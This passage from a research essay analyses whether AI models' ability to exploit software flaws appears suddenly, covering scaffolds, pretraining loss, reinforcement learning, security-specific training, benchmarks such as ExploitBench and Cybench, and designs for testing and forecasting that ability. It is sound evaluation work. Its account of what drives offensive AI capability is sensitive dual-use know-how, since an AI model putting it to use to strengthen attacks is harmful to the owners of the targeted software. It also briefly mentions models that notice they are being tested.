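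Very small models contribute much less. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, used a swarm of seven agents, each running a 1.2-billion-parameter model, to look for nine flaws that they had planted in a 550-line program. The complete system, which also included fixed patterns for recognising dangerous code and a set of handwritten test inputs, found all nine. Without those parts, the agents identified two of the faulty lines and could not use any of the flaws to crash the program.

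Conventional software did nearly all the work. The researchers also developed the system over five versions using the same nine flaws, and they say its perfect score should not be taken as an estimate of its performance elsewhere. They conclude that reports should separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. In their experiment, the swarm only had to find flaws, not write exploits for them.

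Riegler and colleagues also describe AgentFlow, an automated search for better scaffolds that provides stronger evidence of what open models can do. Using an open model with 32 billion active parameters, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The vendor confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that allowed a sandbox escape. The search used about 32,000 processor-hours (192 processors for a week), compared with eight processor-hours in the study by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues. Finding a flaw in a sandbox is also a different task from building a complete exploit, so AgentFlow and ExploitBench are not directly comparable.

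### From zero to one, or just cheaper

Retries can raise a score above zero only if the model already has some chance of success. Other help can create that chance by removing an obstacle outside the model, such as a turn limit that ends an attempt before the agent can submit the flag.

Scaffolding is therefore most likely to produce a first success when a model can already do most of the task. GPT-5.5 was one capability short of a complete exploit before it produced one with Codex. By contrast, none of the eight public models used a V8 flaw to run its own code in nearly a thousand coached attempts. Their difficulty with the sandbox evidently went beyond stopping early, though much larger budgets or a team of agents might still have helped.

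Better scaffolding can make a stage much cheaper for a model that can already complete it. GPT-5.5's attempts cost a total of about $490 for each flaw on which it built an engine primitive in the plain scaffold, compared with about $60 in Codex. Some of the saving came from attempts that Codex ended early, but the number of successes still rose.

The same calculation for code execution gives about $1,400 per flaw for Mythos Preview and $1,200 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The second figure is based on a single success, so it is a poor guide to what another would cost. The cheaper model might be good enough for somebody who would accept any working exploit, but Mythos Preview would have offered far better odds of exploiting a particular flaw.

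## What scale and training add

Better scaffolds and larger budgets get more out of an existing model. When a new model exploits flaws an older one could not, people usually credit "scale", but that word can refer to at least four different things.

### Parameters, compute, loss and reinforcement learning

A developer decides how many parameters a model will have before training starts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common estimate is

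C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 32 billion parameters that reads 2.5 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The developer could spend the same compute on a model half the size and twice as much text.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it does this:

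L = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also report e^L, which they call perplexity. A loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. More parameters, more text and better training methods all lower the loss.

Most developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, software scores the results, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A model can therefore become much more useful while its published loss stays the same.

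Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by comparing smaller models with larger ones, but size is a poor guide to ability when training differs. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a well-known set of exam questions. Meta trained it with less compute but on more text, and filtered that text better.

### A threshold in the loss

That example comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which Zhengxiao Du and others propose replacing size with loss. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all of them. They then tested the models on 12 sets of questions, none about security. In the three longest runs, they tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens to follow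 the scores as the loss fell.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the question sets, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved gradually. The 28 shorter runs, which stopped at 500 billion tokens or fewer, stayed close to chance on all four.

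Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If exploitation follows the same pattern, models should fail at nearly every exploit until their loss falls below some value, and then improve gradually. A small model trained on a lot of text should start to improve at the same loss as a large model trained on less. Evaluators could not predict this improvement from the scores of models whose loss is still above that value. Each stage of an exploit could also have its own threshold, so models might learn to trigger flaws before their loss is low enough for them to escape a sandbox.

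Of the 12 sets, the maths problems are the most like exploitation, because they take several steps and one mistake can spoil the answer. But Du and colleagues scored them only by whether the final answer was right. They tried smoother metrics only on the exam questions, so the maths result is still open to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that harsh scoring can create a jump. Even on the exams, the Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, although Du and colleagues argue that this does not always mean progress on the task.

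A single threshold also seems unlikely to hold for every developer's models. The loss is an average over all the training text, and very little of that text concerns exploits. A developer that trains on more code could produce a model that exploits flaws at a higher overall loss than its competitors' models. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training every model on the same text, which commercial developers do not do. Du and colleagues also tested models without tools or reinforcement learning.

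### Models with the same loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives loss a central role in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 to support the idea that companies should track loss together. Kaplan replied two weeks later with Anthropic's losses and used both sets of figures to argue that loss leaves out a great deal.

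The table gives the figures he relied on. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports them, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article on the same post, gives more detail. The capability index is Anthropic's internal version of one that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
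| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

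Something similar seems to have happened with attacks. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the losses of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over part of that period, the number of practice machines the original PentestGPT compromised rose from five with GPT-4o to eight with GPT-5.2. If the losses were that close and GPT-5.2 had not memorised solutions, most of the improvement must have come from later training and letting the model reason for longer.

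Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models improve without any change in loss. He fitted a linear regression to 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half that rate, with an uncertainty range of roughly a third to three-quarters. The result was nearly the same whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text, which makes it less likely that the trend is an artifact of the text chosen.

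Ivanov's estimate concerns general ability, and exploitation may depend more on later training than performance on the average benchmark does. Developing an exploit takes long sequences of actions and corrections, which a model can practise directly during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

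Lower loss may still matter for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anthropic's fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview. According to a summary on overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects more new abilities at around 0.7. But he could identify the level for mathematics only after a model had reached it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

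### The order within one company

No public study appears to measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities across a family with known sizes and otherwise similar training. The Llama 2 models in the Illinois tests had known sizes, but they all scored zero. The closest evidence comes from ExploitBench, where Lee and Brumley gave each model the same scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview got furthest, followed by Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

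Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which Anthropic sells as its large, medium and small models, rank in the order one would expect if size helped. But Opus is also the newest of the three and Haiku the oldest, and they may have been trained on different text and with different reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 built engine primitives on 12 and 10 of the 41 flaws, a difference that could easily be luck. The large gaps are above Opus and below Sonnet.

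These four models can't show whether there is a threshold, because four points in the expected order would fit a gradual rise, a sudden one, or two separate changes in training. Anthropic's published losses allow a slightly better test, since researchers could plot exploitation scores against loss instead of product names. They would still need models with similar later training, because the three Sonnets in the table show how much ability can vary at the same loss.

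### Training compute in 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Laws in California and New York use that number as the threshold for a frontier model. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute the models needed.

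*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that because the statement covers only "most" models, it would still be true if Mythos Preview and the Fable models had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore tell whether Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation came with an unusually large training run. The total for one run also excludes the compute used for the experiments and artificial training data that made the run efficient. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

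If better methods produce most of the gains, a chart of exploitation skill against training compute could make compute look more or less important than it is. Two models trained with the same compute might differ greatly in skill because one came a year later. A newer model could also outperform an older one trained with more compute, which would make it look as if compute makes models worse.

"Algorithmic" progress may also include changes in the text models are trained on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they scored the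 models on fairly easy questions, so the proportions could be quite different at the frontier. But if text matters even half as much there, a newer model may exploit flaws better partly because it was trained on better explanations of how software works and fails.

### New skills or combinations of old ones

A model might understand a compiler, know how to find an address and write precise code, yet never combine these skills to build an exploit. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine them or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

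The sceptical case comes from a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and others, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and then solved more of the problems when given many attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models quicker to find solutions they could already produce occasionally.

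Even if training taught the model nothing new, as the sceptical account holds, it could still matter a great deal for security. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in that many tries, so it already has the skill if pass@k is measured with a large enough k. Someone limited to five attempts would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing a success. If training then raised the success rate to 50%, the skill would become practical for that person. A very large k can also overstate mathematical ability, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, but exploits are harder to get right by accident.

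Lifan Yuan and others reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model a set of invented functions that each change a string of characters. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one function to the result of another. The model could do this with pairs it had never seen and with chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate correct solutions on the same data did not have these effects. Because the functions were invented, the model could not have learned the combinations from the web.

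The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues tested standard training on standard problems, while Yuan and colleagues designed tasks that a model could solve only by combining skills. Other experiments indicate that the training tasks explain the difference in results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills only in separate problems. They often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

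*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs, so that a model needed the first answer to solve the second problem. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, which were longer than any in training.

| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

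Training on pairs of problems brought the smallest model almost level with one more than three times its size that had trained on single problems. On this kind of task, at least, a change in training can have much the same effect on performance as a change in scale.

Models are still limited in how well they can combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training let the model solve problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations it had not seen. It learned arrangements that split the work evenly sooner than long, lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones. An exploit in which each step depends on the previous one is closer to the lopsided kind.

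The experiments also disagree about how much a model must have learned before reinforcement learning helps. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning greatly improved a model's results on chains of three to five parts when the model had already seen some two-part examples. A model that had learned the individual operations but had seen no two-part examples did not improve at all. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

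One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward. Suppose a model attempts each training task 64 times and earns a reward only for a complete exploit of 20 independent steps. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, it will complete at least one exploit on about 0.2% of the tasks, which leaves training almost no successes to reward. At 80% per step, that rises to about 52% of the tasks. A gradual improvement in pretraining could therefore make reinforcement learning suddenly effective, and exploitation scores would jump after training even though the pretraining loss had fallen smoothly. Developers can soften this effect by starting with short exploits or rewarding intermediate stages. No one seems to have published an experiment that tests for this effect in exploitation.

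### Removing attack material from training

Outsiders can't check Carlini and colleagues' statement that Mythos Preview's exploitation skill was a by-product of general improvements. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments. Any that involve debugging would also have given the model some practice at exploitation.

Even if a company trained two copies of a model, one of them without material about cyberattacks, it would have to interpret the results carefully. Suppose the filtered copy scored 80% on a hacking test, the unfiltered copy 90%, and the company's previous model 30%.

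The filtered copy would have kept 50 of the 60 points that the unfiltered one gained over its predecessor. This would support a moderate form of the by-product claim, since most of the improvement would not have depended on the removed material. It would also suggest that such material helps, because removing it would have doubled the failure rate from 10% to 20%. A harder test might show a larger drop, since scores near 100% leave little room for differences.

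Such a result would not show that a model can learn to hack without relevant training material. Code repositories contain bug reports, security patches and tests that reproduce old flaws, and someone filtering out attack material would probably keep much of this content because it also teaches good programming. Computer science textbooks explain how memory and compilers work. A model could learn most of what it needs from these sources and infer how to use it for attacks. Filters also miss some attack material, especially text that doesn't use the usual vocabulary.

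The comparison with the previous model would be even weaker evidence about the effect of training data. Two generations can differ in size, text, reinforcement learning and ability to use tools, and any of these could have contributed to the rise. A hacking score can also combine finding flaws, exploiting them and solving puzzles, and removing attack material may not reduce these skills equally. To separate the effects of general and specific training, the company would have to report how the removal affected each stage of an exploit, preferably alongside ordinary coding scores to show that the filter had not made the model worse at everything.

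Training models directly on security tasks can improve their performance. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Terry Yue Zhuo and others built 658 capture-the-flag challenges that run automatically and trained open models on just 486 successful attempts. Scores on three security benchmarks rose by up to 11.6 percentage points. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the benchmark challenges with one attempt at each.

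A gain of that size from so few examples suggests that the models already had most of the necessary knowledge and mainly learned how to conduct an attack. This fits the studies of failed attempts, in which agents often understood a flaw but could not build a working exploit. The examples may also have taught habits useful in any long task, such as checking results before continuing. Training another copy of the model on the same number of successful programming attempts would show how much of the gain was specific to security.

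Specific training may matter more for exploits than for other security work. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic avoided training directly on offensive tasks, was closer to Mythos 5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them. If exploitation came entirely from general ability, the two gaps should have been about the same size. But the models differ in other respects too, so the lack of offensive training may not explain the whole difference.

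## How to test whether the ability appeared suddenly

When a new model exploits flaws that its predecessor could not, it often also has new training methods, a new scaffold and a larger budget. To test whether the ability appeared suddenly, researchers have to separate the effects of these changes and measure finely enough to detect any gradual progress before the rise. No public experiment seems to have done both for exploitation, although several have done part of this.

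### Crossing models with scaffolds

Suppose a company tests its older model in a simple scaffold and reports a success rate of 2%. A year later it tests a new model in a better scaffold and reports 30%. Two more tests would show where the improvement came from:

| | Simple scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 25% |
| Newer model | 4% | 30% |

In this example, the better scaffold raises the older model's score by 23 points, while the newer model gains only 2 points over the older one in the simple scaffold. The remaining 3 points of the 28-point rise come from combining the two. If the older model had stayed at 2% in the better scaffold, the conclusion would be quite different, because only the newer model could have used the scaffold. Similarly, the agent team of Zhu and colleagues worked with GPT-4 but exploited nothing with two open models.

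Statisticians call a design that tests every combination factorial. For exploitation, it could look like this:

1. Take six models from one family that share the same training text and methods. Each has about three times the training compute of the one before, so the largest has 243 times as much as the smallest.
2. Fix three scaffolds in advance: a shell and a text editor, the same tools with a memory and reminders to continue, and a team of agents.
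3. Choose 60 flaws that became public after the models' training data ended. They should range from flaws the smallest model can exploit to flaws that defeat every model.
4. Run each combination 20 times with the same token budget. The members of a team share one budget, since the team would otherwise get extra attempts.
5. Record whether each exploit worked and which stages the model completed.

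This makes 6 × 3 × 60 × 20 = 21,600 runs. At an average of $20 each, they would cost $432,000. Lee and Brumley planned 2,337 runs for ExploitBench, across 19 combinations of model and setting. Their nine models came from six companies, so they could compare products but not trace progress within one model family.

More runs can't fully make up for a small number of flaws. If a model always exploits 30 of the 60 flaws and never exploits the others, a thousand more runs would add no information. Its 50% score would still have a standard error of about 6 percentage points as an estimate of its success rate on similar flaws. Estimates of the differences between the models would be more precise, because every model attempts the same flaws.

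The researchers should also write down beforehand which results would support which explanation:

| Explanation | Complete exploits | Separate stages | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding steps | Rise quickly from near zero | Each stage improves gradually, and the stage rates multiply to roughly the overall rate | Similar pattern in each |
| Real threshold | Rise quickly between two neighbouring models | At least one stage also jumps, even with many repeats | Jump at about the same model in each |
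| Better elicitation | Rise quickly only when the scaffold changes | Older models also get further | Within each scaffold, models improve gradually |
| Model and scaffold together | Rise quickly only for stronger models in a better scaffold | Depends on what the scaffold supplies | Older models gain little from the better one |

Some stages of exploitation could improve gradually and others suddenly. On V8, for example, most stages might improve gradually while the ability to escape the sandbox appears suddenly. Complete exploits would then increase suddenly for software with such a sandbox, but perhaps not for websites.

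### Finding success rates close to zero

Twenty runs per flaw are still too few to detect low success rates reliably. A model that exploits a flaw in 1% of its attempts has an 82% chance of failing all twenty. Researchers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A series of models with success rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 50% would probably score 0, 0, 0 and about 50% in a small test, making the improvement look much more sudden than it is.

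Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, dealt with this by letting a model keep trying until it succeeded. In their method, PassUntil, testing continues until r answers have passed, and the estimated success rate is

PU = r / K

where K is the number of answers the model needed. They usually set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 answers.

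Researchers trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and these rates improved steadily with size. One of the tasks was to name a film from a row of emojis, a common example of an emergent ability. With enough attempts, the measured success rate on this task rose smoothly with model size rather than suddenly.

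Hu and colleagues then used the models up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how the largest one would do:

| Test | Predicted success | Actual success | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 0.05% error, which is the best of the four. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one and used about 2.6 times the training compute, so the predictions covered only a small increase in scale. Even so, a 19% error is a good result for an ability that most tests would have scored at zero.

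Stopping at the first success makes weak models look better than they are, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. The estimates average 4.7% when the true success rate is 1%, and about nine times the true rate when it is 0.01%. Since the exaggeration is greatest for the weakest models, it could make a sharp rise look more gradual. Waiting for at least two successes and estimating the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1), where r is the number of successes and K the number of attempts, removes the bias.

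Exploitation partly suits this method, because random guessing almost never produces a working exploit. On a four-option question, guessing is right 25% of the time, and Hu and colleagues say the noise can hide small improvements. But an exploit attempt costs far more than a short answer. In ExploitBench's plain scaffold, 100,000 attempts at one flaw would cost about $77,000 with the cheapest model and $20 million with Mythos Preview.

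Measuring each stage separately takes fewer attempts. Suppose a model triggers a flaw in 50% of attempts, builds an engine primitive in 20% of the attempts that get that far, escapes the sandbox in 5% of those, and runs its own code in 2% of those. Its overall success rate is then 0.01%. Researchers would need about 30,000 full attempts to be likely to see at least one success, but if they started the model at the last stage, they could expect three successes in 150 attempts. This method might overestimate the overall success rate, since agents can be less reliable late in a long attempt.

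### The shape of the curve

Small success rates also make it possible to test the compounding explanation directly. Hu and colleagues use a formula similar to that of Schaeffer and colleagues:

P = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where P is the success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln P) = ln c − α·ln N

If researchers plot ln(−ln P) against ln N, the points should fall on a straight line. Requiring 20 equally reliable steps instead of one raises every point by ln 20, so the line moves up but keeps the same slope. For instance, success rates of 80%, 90% and 95% per step are spaced as far apart on this plot as the much lower rates for the whole exploit.

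Models improve at different speeds on the steps of a real task. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows its own straight line, progress on the whole task slows down on this plot, because the easy steps soon stop mattering and progress depends on the slowest one. Compounding of this kind can make progress look sudden on an ordinary chart, but it can't make the curve on this plot speed up.

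The researchers found that in five of eight tasks where models had to copy an unusual pattern from a few examples, performance improved faster and faster as models grew. They call this "accelerated emergence". They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one which starts out worse but improves faster eventually takes over. This idea fits their data, but they describe their test of it as superficial.

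Similarly, a model might learn an exploitation technique that avoids the hardest step. If exploitation scores accelerated on this plot, simple compounding would be an unlikely explanation. Acceleration would still not prove a threshold, because a growing ability to notice and repair failed steps could also cause it.

### How task difficulty changes the curve

A benchmark can produce a sudden rise simply because its tasks are all about equally hard. A common way to model this is

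P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

The same gain in ability can produce a large or small jump in score, depending on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If every task has the same difficulty, and the old model's ability is four points below it and the new model's is four points above, the score rises from about 2% to 98%. If difficulties are instead spread evenly over 24 points, three times the eight-point gain, with the same midpoint, the same two models score about 33% and 67%, because the new model has moved past only a third of the tasks.

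Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. If a model goes from never exploiting a flaw to always exploiting it, but at a different point for each flaw, the average over a varied set will rise smoothly. Researchers therefore need a separate curve for each task as well as the average.

The V8 tasks in ExploitBench probably produce steeper rises than a mixed benchmark would, because many of them share the obstacle of the sandbox.

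Expert ratings can help choose a spread of difficulties, but they are imprecise. Anthropic rates its security challenges from 0 to 10. An easy one should take a person less than an hour and a half, and a hard one more than four hours. The company calls these times "very rough", and what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. It is better to estimate difficulty from the results of several models and then check the estimates on other models.

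A benchmark also needs tasks beyond the reach of the best model, and those don't stay hard for long. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, as saying that the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Once models score close to 100%, those with very different abilities differ by only a few failed tasks. Researchers who add harder tasks should keep some of the old ones so they can compare old and new models on one scale.

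### Forecasts as the strictest test

Wei and colleagues' definition depends on whether weaker models' results would have predicted the ability, so the most direct test is to try predicting it. Researchers would publish a forecast based on the weaker models' results, with a margin of uncertainty, and then test the stronger model. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards, because it is easy to find some smooth curve that fits known results.

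Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked on the most difficult case, where every available model performs at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at an earlier stage of pretraining, and that more examples shift it further. They fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and found the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise for each number. They described the results with

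E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants to fit. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The forecasts held for larger models on four standard language and mathematics tests. On two tests, the method worked with about a quarter of the training compute at which the ability appeared, and on the other two with about half. The researchers accepted a forecast if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is fairly generous, because they estimate that lowering the loss by only 0.15 would require scaling Llama 2 from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters.

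That estimate comes from Snell and colleagues' forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which all the Llama 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because testing it requires a larger model trained on the same data.

The same approach could work for exploitation, using records of successful exploits as training examples. However, Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective when an agent has to combine many different skills. The method also provides only a short early warning, of two to four times the compute, and it requires saved copies of models that usually only the developer has.

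Outsiders can more easily use the approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers collected ordinary benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The researchers then used an S-shaped curve, like the one for task difficulty, to predict performance on harder tests from these dimensions.

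Most of the curves were fitted to 47 weaker models and tested on 30 stronger ones. Four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth curves, and the weaker models' results roughly predicted where the steep part would be. Training compute was a much worse predictor, because some model families get more ability out of the same compute. The method also predicted GPT-4's score well from weaker models on two collections of agent tasks, neither about exploitation.

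Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before the next models came out. That September, they checked their forecasts against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the forecasts had been accurate. This is strong evidence that some apparently sudden abilities are predictable, although the weaker models in these tests often scored slightly above chance. Fitting a curve to exploitation scores that were all zero would be much harder, so researchers would first need to give models more attempts or partial credit.

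Applying this method to exploitation would also test the claim that the ability is a by-product of general progress. If it is, a model's exploitation score should be close to the score predicted from its general benchmark results. A model with a lot of specialised security training should score higher than predicted.

### A forecast that was too slow

One forecast did cover a security benchmark, Cybench. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested 17 models in a simple scaffold. They then extrapolated the best models' Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two answers on a public website, and used an S-shaped curve to convert it into a predicted Cybench score.

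They made one forecast for the simple scaffold and another that included the best publicly reported results:

| | Simple scaffold | Best public results | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% | 82% by November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Date of reaching 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 | 93% in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Progress was clearly faster than forecast. Opus 4.6 reached 90% in February 2026, two months before the start of the forecast's 95% interval for that score. In backtests on other benchmarks, the forecasting method was typically off by about 10 percentage points, but some of those tests covered only two months.

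The later results are not exactly comparable to the forecast, because Anthropic left out one of the 40 challenges when it tested Opus 4.5 and three when it tested Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had failed the missing challenge, it would have scored 80%, still well above the forecast. If Opus 4.6 had failed all three, it would have scored 86%, so its lead over the second forecast is less certain. The challenges were also public, so newer models may have seen solutions during training.

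But a forecast can be too low even if the ability did not jump. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before the new reasoning systems, and they warned that those systems might speed up progress. Anthropic gives scores for three Claude models on the same smaller set of challenges, and these rose in fairly even steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60%, Opus 4.5 scored 79%, and Opus 4.6 scored 93%, so the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.5 and then by 3.5. That is very fast, but it does not look like an ability that was absent in one model and present in the next.

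Forecasting several abilities at once would help with this problem. If a method predicts programming and mathematics well but badly underestimates exploitation, something specific to exploitation has probably changed. If it underestimates everything, general progress was faster than expected. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast programming scores, and their forecasts show how much elicitation matters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, they predicted scores for January 2026 of 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best public methods. The gap for Cybench was only 11 points, probably because far fewer people had tried to improve results on it.

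### Luck in training

Even six models from one family may not be enough, because two training runs with the same design and data can turn out differently. Each run begins with random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. (In security benchmarks, "seed" often just means a repeated test of the same finished model.)

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* followed one random seed across several sizes of small model and found that an ability sometimes improved smoothly and sometimes jumped. The study also randomised the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. On a set of exam questions, some copies stayed near zero while others reached or passed the level of guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, the copies consistently scored around or above that level. The chance of learning an ability could therefore rise gradually with size, even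 if each model either has the ability or doesn't.

For example, suppose small, medium and large models have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of learning some skill. A company that trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing a single clean jump, either between small and medium or between medium and large, even though the chance of learning the skill rose by the same amount each time.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a cause for some of these jumps. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier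 parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, that version could do the task too.

Nobody knows whether this kind of luck affects exploitation ability in the largest models. They may learn each skill so reliably that luck hardly matters, or one missing skill may still block a long attack. A company is unlikely to train ten copies of its best model to find out. It could instead repeat only the last, cheaper stage of training, or test versions saved at short intervals during training to see whether the ability appeared suddenly.

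### Refusals, shortcuts and models that notice the test

A model that refuses to attack anything gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. Suppose an older model refuses in half of its runs and succeeds in 20% of the rest, while a newer one never refuses and also succeeds in 20%. The score doubles from 10% to 20% with no change in skill.

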